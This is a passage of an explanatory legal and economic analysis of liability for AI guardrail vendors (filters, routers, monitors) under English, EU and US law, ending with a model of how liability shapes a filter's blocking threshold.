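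Advertised accuracy can change the result, but only if the figure covers the kind of harm that occurred. A vendor might truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy after testing its filter on hate speech, but that figure doesn't measure how well the filter handles questions about painkillers. If the vendor presented it as a measure of medical safety, the pharmacy could use it to show what the vendor had undertaken to do and why the pharmacy relied on it. IAPP notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against exaggerating how accurate or unbiased their results are, so a regulator might take an interest too.

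A candid figure has the opposite effect. If the vendor told the pharmacy in writing that the filter didn't check doses, the pharmacy can hardly claim it relied on the filter for that. The customer might lose her claim against the vendor because of a document she never saw. That seems fair to the vendor, and she would have a stronger case against the pharmacy, which knew about the gap and kept the chatbot running.

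### The English approach

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement on how English law applies to AI harms. The statement isn't binding (Mills & Reeve, *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but courts have cited the group's earlier work on cryptoassets and digital securities. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI value chain, and negligence law to cover most people outside those contracts.

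A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe the patient a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. A general-purpose model's developer is less likely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. A filter built for pharmacies looks similar to the scan tool, particularly since a customer is less able than a radiologist to notice a mistake. A general harm filter falls somewhere between the scan tool and the general-purpose model.

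The taskforce also thinks a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. That could apply to almost every filter vendor, since filters need updating as people find ways around them. A&O Shearman recognises this might discourage updates, but argues that failing to update would make injuries more likely and could itself be careless. That argument is persuasive for a vendor that expects to owe a duty anyway, but less so for one that hopes to owe none.

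A company could also owe a duty because it created a "source of danger" that someone else misused. The taskforce expects such cases to be rare and compares general-purpose AI with knives, whose makers know that some buyers will commit crimes. This theory suits a claim against a company that released a dangerous model better than a claim against a filter vendor, whose product normally reduces the danger.

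Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that courts would use industry guidance and expert evidence to judge carelessness, and might reject a claim if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted the failure. It is not hard to predict that a chatbot might get a dose wrong. Slaughter and May adds that, for false statements by chatbots, the taskforce would focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than on the output. The customer's lawyers should probably take the same approach to the filter, and spend more time on the tests the vendor ran before launch than on the score of 0.15.

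She has little recourse under English law if nobody was careless. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce thinks the Act generally covers AI only inside a physical product. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to English law, announced in July 2025 that it would review how product liability law treats pure software.

### Software as a product in the European Union

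The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* imposes strict liability for defective products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the company that develops it as the manufacturer. The older rules still cover products marketed before that date, although a later update that substantially modifies a product can make it count as a new product.

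At the pharmacy, the chatbot could be the product and the filter one of its components. A component is any item, physical or not, that is built into a product or connected to it. The term includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. The filter's vendor might argue that it supplies a service, and the Directive doesn't cover services as such. That argument looks weak for an automated filter, because cloud software counts as a product. It is stronger for a monitoring vendor whose analysts read logs and write reports.

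The component must also be within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its integration. The pharmacy can count as a manufacturer because it developed the chatbot for its own use, and its control is easy to show because it chose the filter. A gateway company wouldn't control the filter merely by making it technically possible to plug one in or by recommending certain brands.

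The vendor of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective, unless the fault lay in the product's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. The filter vendor would use this defence if the pharmacy had raised the threshold against its advice or turned off the fact checker. The customer could also sue the pharmacy, and a contract between the two companies couldn't take away her rights against either.

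The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It excludes pure economic loss and gives rights only to individuals, so the rival shop in event C can't claim. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the pharmacy built its filter from a volunteer's free code, the pharmacy could be liable for a defect in that code but the volunteer couldn't. A company that releases free code to attract paying customers may find it harder to claim the exemption.

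The exclusion of information is hardest to apply in event A. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the Court of Justice held under the older law that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An overdose recommendation is also advice with a wrong number. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot supplied information, while the customer would say that the answer came from running software, which the Directive covers.

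The *KRONE* argument is less useful to a filter vendor because the customer's complaint is that the filter failed to do its job, not that it gave her bad advice. If courts treated the chatbot's answers as information but the filter as a product, the company that checked the answer could face strict liability when the company that trained the model didn't. A court might avoid that odd result by treating the chatbot's whole system as the product.

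### A smoke alarm with a known miss rate

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and the needs of its users. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33, in the explanatory preamble, gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a product.

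Article 7 of the Directive makes a product's failure to protect relevant to whether it was defective, and this could be the Directive's most important provision for guardrail companies. A filter usually causes harm by doing nothing, whereas an ordinary product does something dangerous, such as catching fire. Without Article 7, a vendor might argue that its filter hurt nobody.

A filter's vendor could argue that the filter isn't meant to prevent damage. A filter that keeps a chatbot on the subject of pharmacy products protects the business from embarrassment, but filters that look for signs of self-harm or compare doses with the leaflet are meant to prevent injuries. A court might have to decide the purpose of each category of filter separately. A monitor is more like a smoke alarm than a filter is, since it warns people without stopping anything, while a router meant to cut costs isn't like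 a smoke alarm at all.

The comparison also has a numerical problem. Suppose one in ten smoke alarms is defective, and that a defective alarm misses half of all fires while a non-defective one misses one in 1,000. If 10,000 homes each had a fire, the 1,000 defective alarms would fail 500 times and the 9,000 others nine times. An alarm that fails is therefore about 98 percent likely to be defective.

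A single miss by a filter is much weaker evidence of a defect than a smoke alarm's silence during a fire. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten filters is defective, and that defective filters miss 20 percent of dangerous answers while sound ones miss 5 percent. If 10,000 filters each received one dangerous answer, the defective filters would miss 200 and the sound ones 450, so a filter that missed an answer would be only about 31 percent likely to be defective.

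The words "any failure" could still support a stricter reading, in which each miss counts against the filter regardless of the statistics. But the failure is one factor in a longer list, so a court can give it less weight when even a good filter would have failed. A pattern of failures should count for much more. If the vendor sold the filter to pharmacies as a medical safety check and it missed most answers with a wrong dose, it would look very much like an alarm that didn't detect smoke.

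Publishing the miss rate wouldn't fully protect the vendor. A product must be as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect, and according to the Directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor whose medical filter missed 40 percent of overdoses couldn't escape liability by disclosing that rate in the manual. A 5 percent rate is easier to defend if it is about as good as current methods allow, and under the Directive, the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective. A vendor can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Member states may restrict this defence, however, and it is difficult to use if the vendor has published the miss rate.

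### Chatbots and components in American product law

In the United States, product liability law varies by state, and courts are still deciding whether it covers AI. The leading early decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on similar technology.

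The defendants said that the app wasn't a product. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge disagreed in part, holding that the app was a product for claims about its defects but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the complaint contained both kinds of allegation, some about what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide and others about design choices. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

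Google didn't run the app, so its position was closer to a guardrail company's. The judge let the claim against Google continue under the component-parts doctrine. Under the usual version of that doctrine, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the combination was defective. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), the allegations that mattered included that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app.

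Most filter vendors have little part in designing the products that use their filters. A vendor that sells the same connection to thousands of customers hasn't substantially participated in designing a pharmacy's chatbot, but one whose engineers wrote the pharmacy's rules, picked the threshold and tested the finished service might have. Either vendor could be liable if the filter itself was defective. IAPP mentions two possible defences, that the defect came from the client's specifications and that the client had substantially modified the software.

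The *Garcia* ruling decided whether the case could continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the allegations. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as extending an approach from the social media addiction cases, where courts also looked at how a feature worked rather than whether software in general was a product.

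The National Law Review reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, partly because it lacked safety features. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about a killing and suicide, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) indicates that the dispute over the pause was about overlapping proceedings, not about whether ChatGPT is a product. In May, Google argued in another suicide case that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable for product liability claims (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

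Filters fit product law better than chatbots do. A filter's decision to allow an answer expresses hardly any idea, so the vendor can't easily rely on the exception in *Garcia*. Many states also expect the claimant to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. The National Law Review explains that this is hard with a language model, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. With a filter, the customer's expert can propose a lower threshold or a leaflet check and test the change on the same answer. The vendor would then ask how many harmless messages the new design would have blocked.

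### What the customer has to prove

Under the Directive, the customer has to prove a defect, but not a duty of care or carelessness. An American design-defect claim often falls between this standard and negligence. It doesn't formally depend on the vendor's conduct, but arguing about a reasonable alternative design can be much like arguing about reasonable care.

Causation is a problem for every type of claim. Suppose the vendor's filter catches 60 of every 100 dangerous dosage answers, and a careful vendor's filter would catch the same 60 plus another 30. The customer received one of the 40 answers that the actual filter missed, so there is a 75 percent chance (30 in 40) that proper care would have saved her. That is enough where a court asks whether causation is more likely than not. If the better filter would catch only 75 in total, the chance falls to 37.5 percent (15 in 40), and she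 would probably lose even though the vendor was careless.

The customer can avoid relying on these averages if somebody kept the text of the answer. An expert could then run it through a properly designed filter to see whether the filter stops it. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce expects such experiments to help, including simulations that compare different guardrails. If a company carelessly failed to keep the answer, an English court may treat the customer's evidence generously and the company's critically. The taskforce also raises the possibility of a looser causation test, under which the customer would only have to show that the vendor materially increased her risk of harm, but English courts have so far kept that test for unusual personal injury cases.

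The Directive gives her more definite help. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor refuses, the court presumes the filter was defective. If she proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link. If a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it as long as she shows it is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

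The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions. If it kept the overdose answer, it could run that answer through a better filter and show that the better filter would have missed it too. If it kept nothing, it could rebut the presumption only with averages. In an American negligence case, however, the missing text would usually hurt the customer more than the vendor.

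## Legal duties to have safeguards, and whether a vendor can take them over

Negligence and product liability matter only after somebody has been hurt. Other laws require a company to have safeguards in place, and a regulator can penalise a company that ignores these laws even if nobody is harmed. The laws rarely mention guardrail vendors. They mostly bind the vendors' customers, who may hire a vendor to provide the safeguards.

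### Whom the EU AI Act names

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes providers of general-purpose AI models, providers of AI systems (usually applications with a narrower purpose) and deployers, which use an AI system under their own authority. The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than the industry does. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on another company's model and runs it under its own name is both the chatbot's provider and its deployer. If it had bought a finished chatbot, it would normally be only the deployer.

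The Act has no separate role for a guardrail company. Such a company can be the provider of its own AI system, a supplier to someone else's, or both.

The duties of model providers do little to protect the customer in event A. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but a wrong dose from a pharmacy chatbot isn't among the four that they must always consider under the voluntary code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

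Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. A chatbot that repeats what the leaflet says is probably neither. If the pharmacy offered a calculator that worked out each patient's dose from their weight and other medicines, that might well be a medical device, and a high-risk AI system if an outside body had to assess it.

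Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

### Filters and routers as AI systems

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A filter built on a classifier easily fits this definition, because its score is a prediction and a block is a decision. A router like OpenRouter's, which uses a model to rate each request, does too. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a list of banned words isn't an AI system. A monitor that only stores logs isn't one either, but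 a monitor that evaluates answers automatically probably is.

The vendor takes on little legal burden just because its filter is an AI system. It has to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that legislators softened in 2026, but the heavier obligations depend on whether the filter is classified as high-risk. A filter is most likely to be classified that way as a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified that term. A safety component is part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control doesn't qualify,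 unless its failure would endanger health and safety. (The Product Liability Directive's "component" is much wider, and covers parts that have nothing to do with safety.)

A filter that checks the dose calculator's answers against the leaflet is clearly a safety component, and a filter for swear words clearly isn't. A router designed to save money could also qualify if a malfunction might send dosing questions to a model that nobody had tested on medicine. This failure test is harder to apply to the router in event A because it only followed the pharmacy's low-cost setting.

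According to the amendment's preamble, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, so a vendor has some reason to describe its dose check as a convenience feature. The failure test should limit this tactic, and most filter vendors won't need it anyway. For example, a filter in an ordinary shopping chatbot can prevent injuries without being high-risk, because the chatbot isn't a product that requires third-party assessment.

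### Adding, weakening or switching off a filter

Article 25 of the Act can make another company the provider of a high-risk system. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists the triggers as white-labelling a third party's system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it when assessing the system's conformity with the Act, and it either affects that conformity or changes the system's purpose.

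Suppose the pharmacy buys a finished dose calculator with a built-in filter. If the manual allows thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, changing the threshold within that range doesn't make the pharmacy a provider, because the original provider planned for it. Switching the filter off probably does make the pharmacy a provider if the original provider relied on the filter to meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. A deployer must also follow the system's instructions for use, so the pharmacy could breach the Act even if the change wasn't substantial.

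Adding a filter can count too, even if done with good intentions. A new filter that deleted warnings from the calculator's answers could affect the calculator's conformity, but one that only sent alerts to a pharmacist probably wouldn't. Article 25 applies to third parties as well as deployers, so a filter vendor that remotely lowered the protection on its own initiative might itself become the provider.

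Switching off the filter in the pharmacy's ordinary chatbot wouldn't trigger Article 25, because the chatbot isn't high-risk and its purpose would stay the same, but using the chatbot to calculate individual doses might trigger it.

When another company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status but must help the new one. Under the amendment, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably put this in their contracts, since it is easy to add.

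### What a supplier must put in writing

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule written for guardrail companies. It covers any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system, so a filter can be covered even if it isn't high-risk itself. The supplier and the high-risk system's provider must agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

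For the dose calculator, a useful agreement would cover how often the filter misses dosing errors, notice of changes to the filter's model and a way for the provider to test the filter. The router's operator might have to explain which models could receive a question, and the monitoring vendor how long it keeps the logs. The article doesn't set a maximum miss rate or give patients a right to see the agreement. But the amendment made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

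The duty doesn't apply to third parties that make tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. NVIDIA can therefore publish the NeMo Guardrails library without signing an agreement with everyone who builds it into a high-risk system. A vendor that runs the same library as a paid service probably can't use the exception, because it supplies a service rather than the free code. If the provider of the dose calculator uses the free version, it still has to meet the Act's requirements, but this duty doesn't require anyone to give it the missing information.

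None of Article 25 applies yet. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has imposed one duty to have safeguards by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes.

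The preamble lists prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including circumvention of the filter.

The company that puts an image generator on the market has to meet this test, but a separate vendor whose filter only classifies images does not. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so a business whose tool produces such an image by accident hasn't broken it. If the image company buys its filter, it needs the vendor to pass on customers' reports of bypasses, because the image company is legally expected to correct those bypasses.

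### *Russmedia* and vendors that keep prompts

Data protection law also applies before anyone is hurt, and *Russmedia* shows how demanding it can be. In that ruling of 2 December 2025, the CJEU held that a host's exemption from liability doesn't override the GDPR. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unidentified person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but copies had already appeared on other sites. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court then found for Russmedia because it was merely a host.

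The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller under the GDPR, meaning a company that helps decide why and how to process personal data. Before publication, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. If neither was true, it had to refuse the advertisement unless another legal exception applied. It also had to take measures against the copying of such advertisements.

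Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) describes readings that range from one unusual kind of advertisement to every hosting service. Daphne Keller, a Stanford researcher and former Google lawyer, suggested that the court might have "casually dismantled 80% of the DSA". The text offers support for the broad reading, because the court reasoned that Articles 12 to 15 of the e-Commerce Directive can't interfere with the GDPR, and those articles protect conduits and caches as well as hosts. A proxy filter that qualifies as a conduit would therefore gain little from that status in a data protection case. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in the Linklaters article *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, think the same approach is likely under the DSA.

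The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) in September. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) notes that respondents welcomed its confirmation that the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank. That confirmation is hard to reconcile with Cisse and O'Connell's view that *Russmedia* gives the GDPR precedence.

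A guardrail vendor's duties depend heavily on whether it is a controller or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. A filter vendor that scores the painkiller question for the pharmacy and then discards it is probably a processor. If it keeps the question to train its next filter, it is likely to be a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. Cisse and O'Connell explain that the court treated Russmedia similarly when it passed content to third parties for its own purposes.

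After *Russmedia*, a filter vendor that reserves the right to reuse every prompt "to improve the service" is taking a risk even if it has never done so. The court gave weight to terms that let Russmedia copy, modify and transfer its users' content. The court's Advocate General had argued that judges should look at what a company does and ignore terms it never uses. He seems right, because such clauses are common and are weak evidence of how a company handles data.

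A question about painkillers may also be health data if the vendor can link it to a customer. Controllers need a general legal basis for using such data and a further justification, such as explicit consent. The EDPB accepts that a company's legitimate interests may provide the general basis for voluntary searches for illegal content. They don't provide the further justification, and a wrong dose usually isn't illegal content. A monitoring vendor that reads logs for medical mistakes has a stronger legal position if it acts on the pharmacy's instructions and the pharmacy has a lawful reason to give them.

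*Russmedia*'s duty to check before publication fits a chatbot less well, because the answer goes to one shopper, not the whole internet. It also doesn't help the rival shop in event C, since the GDPR protects people, not companies. If the chatbot had accused the shop's owner by name, she might have a data protection claim.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Some American states now require safeguards in companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits an operator from letting such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and the operator must publish its details. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual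 losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties.

Both laws bind the operator that offers the companion to users. A vendor that only supplies the filter isn't normally an operator. Neither law covers a chatbot used only for customer service, so the pharmacy's chatbot is exempt. If the pharmacy launched an app that chatted with lonely customers every evening, both laws would probably bind it. The stock refusal in event B wouldn't be enough for a user of that app who really was suicidal, because it doesn't tell her where to find help.

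### Buying a safeguard and keeping the duty

The pharmacy could hire a vendor to detect suicidal messages in its companion app and display the crisis number. Neither the California nor the New York law requires the pharmacy to build that software itself. But if the vendor's software stopped showing the number, the pharmacy, as the operator, would still be responsible for the failure.

The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar question about brakes in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A driver hit another car after her brakes failed. A mechanic had badly overhauled them about three months earlier, and she had no reason to suspect a problem. The court held that she couldn't delegate her duty to keep the brakes in working order, so she was liable for the mechanic's negligence. It relied partly on section 424 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which says that anyone required by statute to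 provide safeguards for other people's safety is liable for harm caused by a contractor's failure to provide them.

No court seems to have applied this rule to an AI filter, but a statutory duty to provide crisis referrals closely resembles the driver's duty in the brake case. But the court refused to make drivers liable for every brake failure, and the injured person still had to show that somebody had been negligent. A pharmacy whose vendor had been careful could therefore argue that an occasional missed message didn't breach the pharmacy's duty of care, although it would still have to satisfy the exact words of the statute.

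The wording of each law determines how much buying a safeguard helps a company comply. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes tests whether the system has adequate safeguards, so a filter that works counts whether it was bought or built in-house. New York requires reasonable efforts, and choosing a vendor with good test results is useful evidence of them, unlike picking the cheapest filter without testing it. In California, a vendor can run the protocol, but the operator has to maintain it and publish the details.

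The GDPR has the clearest rules on outsourcing. A controller may hire a processor, but it must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees and bind it by contract. The controller remains responsible for complying with the law, and the processor has its own duties, including security. Similarly, buying a guardrail can make the vendor responsible without relieving the buyer of responsibility. If the filter vendor agreed to run the crisis referrals that California requires, an injured user could also try to sue the vendor for negligent undertaking.

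A customer's promise doesn't necessarily protect the vendor either. According to a note on Danish law published by Mondaq, a technology company takes a high risk if it knowingly lifts guardrails against copying famous faces, voices or films at a client's request. It adds that the client's warranty doesn't fully protect the company when there are obvious warning signs. The note is about intellectual property and likeness, but a vendor that switched off a medical filter because the pharmacy had ticked a box to give a similar warranty would face a similar objection.

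The company that keeps the duty may lack the information to perform it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that moving responsibility away from those with practical control can undermine risk management, as has happened in parts of the American software industry. A pharmacy that relies on a vendor should therefore insist on the right to test the filter, see reports of what it missed and receive notice before any setting changes. Article 25(4) will eventually make providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers put such terms in writing, but an ordinary deployer has to negotiate for them. Without them, the vendor could change a threshold and put the pharmacy in breach before anyone there knew.

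## How liability changes what a guardrail blocks

Liability can change a vendor's behaviour before anyone sues. A filter vendor that expects to pay for misses but not for wrongful blocks has a reason to lower its threshold, so that the filter blocks more. If it expects the opposite, it has a reason to raise the threshold. Economists and lawyers developed most of this theory to analyse accountants, internet providers and online marketplaces, but much of it also applies to AI filters.

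### When to make a third party pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, even if that party played only a small part in it. In event A, Calabresi's test would favour making the filter vendor pay if comparing doses with the leaflet would cost the vendor less than making the model reliable on doses would cost the model provider.

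In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on gatekeepers, people who didn't commit or profit from misconduct but might have been able to prevent it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He set four conditions: penalties on the wrongdoer fail to deter serious misconduct; the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct; the gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer objects or tries to go elsewhere; and legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

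Internet providers seemed to meet Kraakman's conditions. Hamdani pointed out in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) that their users were often anonymous, or were teenagers and students who couldn't pay damages, while the providers were easy to find and could block misconduct themselves. Landes and Lichtman asked in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2003) how far this logic should extend, and whether a photocopier maker should compensate authors for illegal copies. Kraakman's last condition suggests not, because the maker has no cheap way to tell legal copies from illegal ones.

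The theory fits the pharmacy's vendors less well than it fit internet providers, because the model provider and the pharmacy in event A are known companies that can probably pay. Hua and Spier (2023) modelled an online platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for the harm, holding them liable is enough to keep them away, and platform liability becomes useful only when they can't. By analogy, the case for holding the filter vendor liable is strongest when the deployer is a start-up with no assets, when an anonymous user tricks the chatbot into helping with a crime, or when an immunity protects the model provider. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that this kind of liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would.

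A filter vendor has more reason of its own to prevent harm than an internet provider does, because it sells safety. But the pharmacy notices only the misses that somebody reports, and the rival shop in event C isn't a customer of any company involved. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that the economic case for broad platform immunity is unsound, partly because platforms have too little incentive to protect people outside their networks. A router that competes on price probably has even less reason to protect the rival shop.

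The layers differ most in their ability to prevent harm. A proxy filter can stop a message, while a filter that returns a score depends on the pharmacy to act on it. A router can keep dosing questions from going to a cheap model, but the pharmacy can bypass the router and connect to that model directly. A monitor is closer to what Kraakman called a whistleblower, who can only report, than to a gatekeeper, who can withhold cooperation.

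The cost of detecting harm depends largely on the type of harm. Checking a dose against a leaflet costs little, but finding out whether a shop committed fraud could require an investigation. A router's operator could test each model on medical questions once and use the results for all its customers, while a monitoring vendor may have to pay people to read logs. At the pharmacy, only a proxy filter that checks doses comes close to meeting all the conditions, and only if the companies behind the chatbot can't pay or have too little reason to take care.

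### A web host that removes too much

Hamdani accepted that internet providers should sometimes be liable, but he showed that making them pay for all the harm their users cause would lead them to remove too much. His example is a website that displays photographs, one in ten of which infringes copyright. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, and each infringing one causes harm of 1,000.

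There are two checking tools, and each costs 20 per photograph. The cautious tool catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no legal ones. The aggressive tool catches 60 percent of the infringing photographs but also removes 10 percent of the legal ones. The web host, which stores the site for a fixed fee, has to pay for any infringement that remains.

| Choice | Net value to society, per photograph | Cost to the host, per photograph |
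|---|---|---|
| No checking | 100 | 100 |
| Cautious tool | 120 | 70 |
| Aggressive tool | 110 | 60 |

The cautious tool is best for society, but the host chooses the aggressive one. The host saves 10 in damages and loses nothing when the tool removes a legal photograph, because its fee stays the same. If the owner ran her own server and faced the same liability, she would choose the cautious tool, because with the aggressive one she would lose the value of her legal photographs.

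Like the host, a filter vendor that charges the pharmacy a fixed price per message earns the same whether it passes the painkiller question or blocks it.

### Where a vendor sets its threshold

The same reasoning gives a formula for a filter's threshold. Suppose the filter gives each message a calibrated score *s*, so that 20 percent of the messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful. A miss costs everyone affected a total of *H*, and a wrongful block costs them *B*. The vendor bears a share *a* of the cost of a miss and a share *b* of the cost of a wrongful block, through damages, contracts and lost business.

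If the vendor lets a message through, its expected cost is *s* × *aH*. If it blocks the message, its expected cost is (1 − *s*) × *bB*, because the block is wrongful only if the message was harmless. Blocking is cheaper for the vendor when *saH* is greater than (1 − *s*)*bB*. Rearranged, this means that the vendor blocks a message when

*s* > *bB* / (*aH* + *bB*).

Suppose a miss costs 900 and a wrongful block costs 100.

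| Vendor's share of a miss (*a*) | Vendor's share of a wrongful block (*b*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (blocks anything with any risk) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (blocks nothing) |

A vendor that bears both costs in full chooses a threshold of 0.10, which also minimises total harm. With a threshold of 0.011, it would block a message that had a 2 percent chance of being harmful, although blocking it would cost 98 on average and letting it through would cost 18. With a threshold of 0.53, it would let through a message that had a 50 percent chance of being harmful, at an average cost of 450, although blocking it would cost 50.

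The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two shares. A vendor that bears a tenth of each cost also chooses 0.10, so a cap on damages doesn't distort the threshold if it reduces both shares equally.

The best threshold also depends on how bad each error is. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, suggest that in content moderation, failing to remove illegal content seems worse than removing lawful content. If *H* is greater than *B*, the best threshold is below 0.5, but calculating how far below requires actual figures for both.

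The self-harm filter described earlier flagged 1,089 messages, of which 90 were real cases. With the costs above, blocking all the flagged messages would cost 99,900 and letting them all through would cost 81,000, so letting them through would be slightly better. But a low threshold isn't over-blocking when the harm is grave enough, and missing someone at risk of suicide could easily be much worse than the 900 assumed here. If each miss cost 9,900, letting the messages through would cost 891,000, and blocking them would clearly be right.

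A gentler response can also justify a lower threshold, because interrupting a harmless question then matters much less. Suppose the pharmacy's filter offered a call with a pharmacist instead of a stock refusal. If this prevented as much harm but cut the cost of a wrongful block from 100 to 10, the best threshold would fall from 0.10 to 0.011.

### Immunity for blocks and liability for misses

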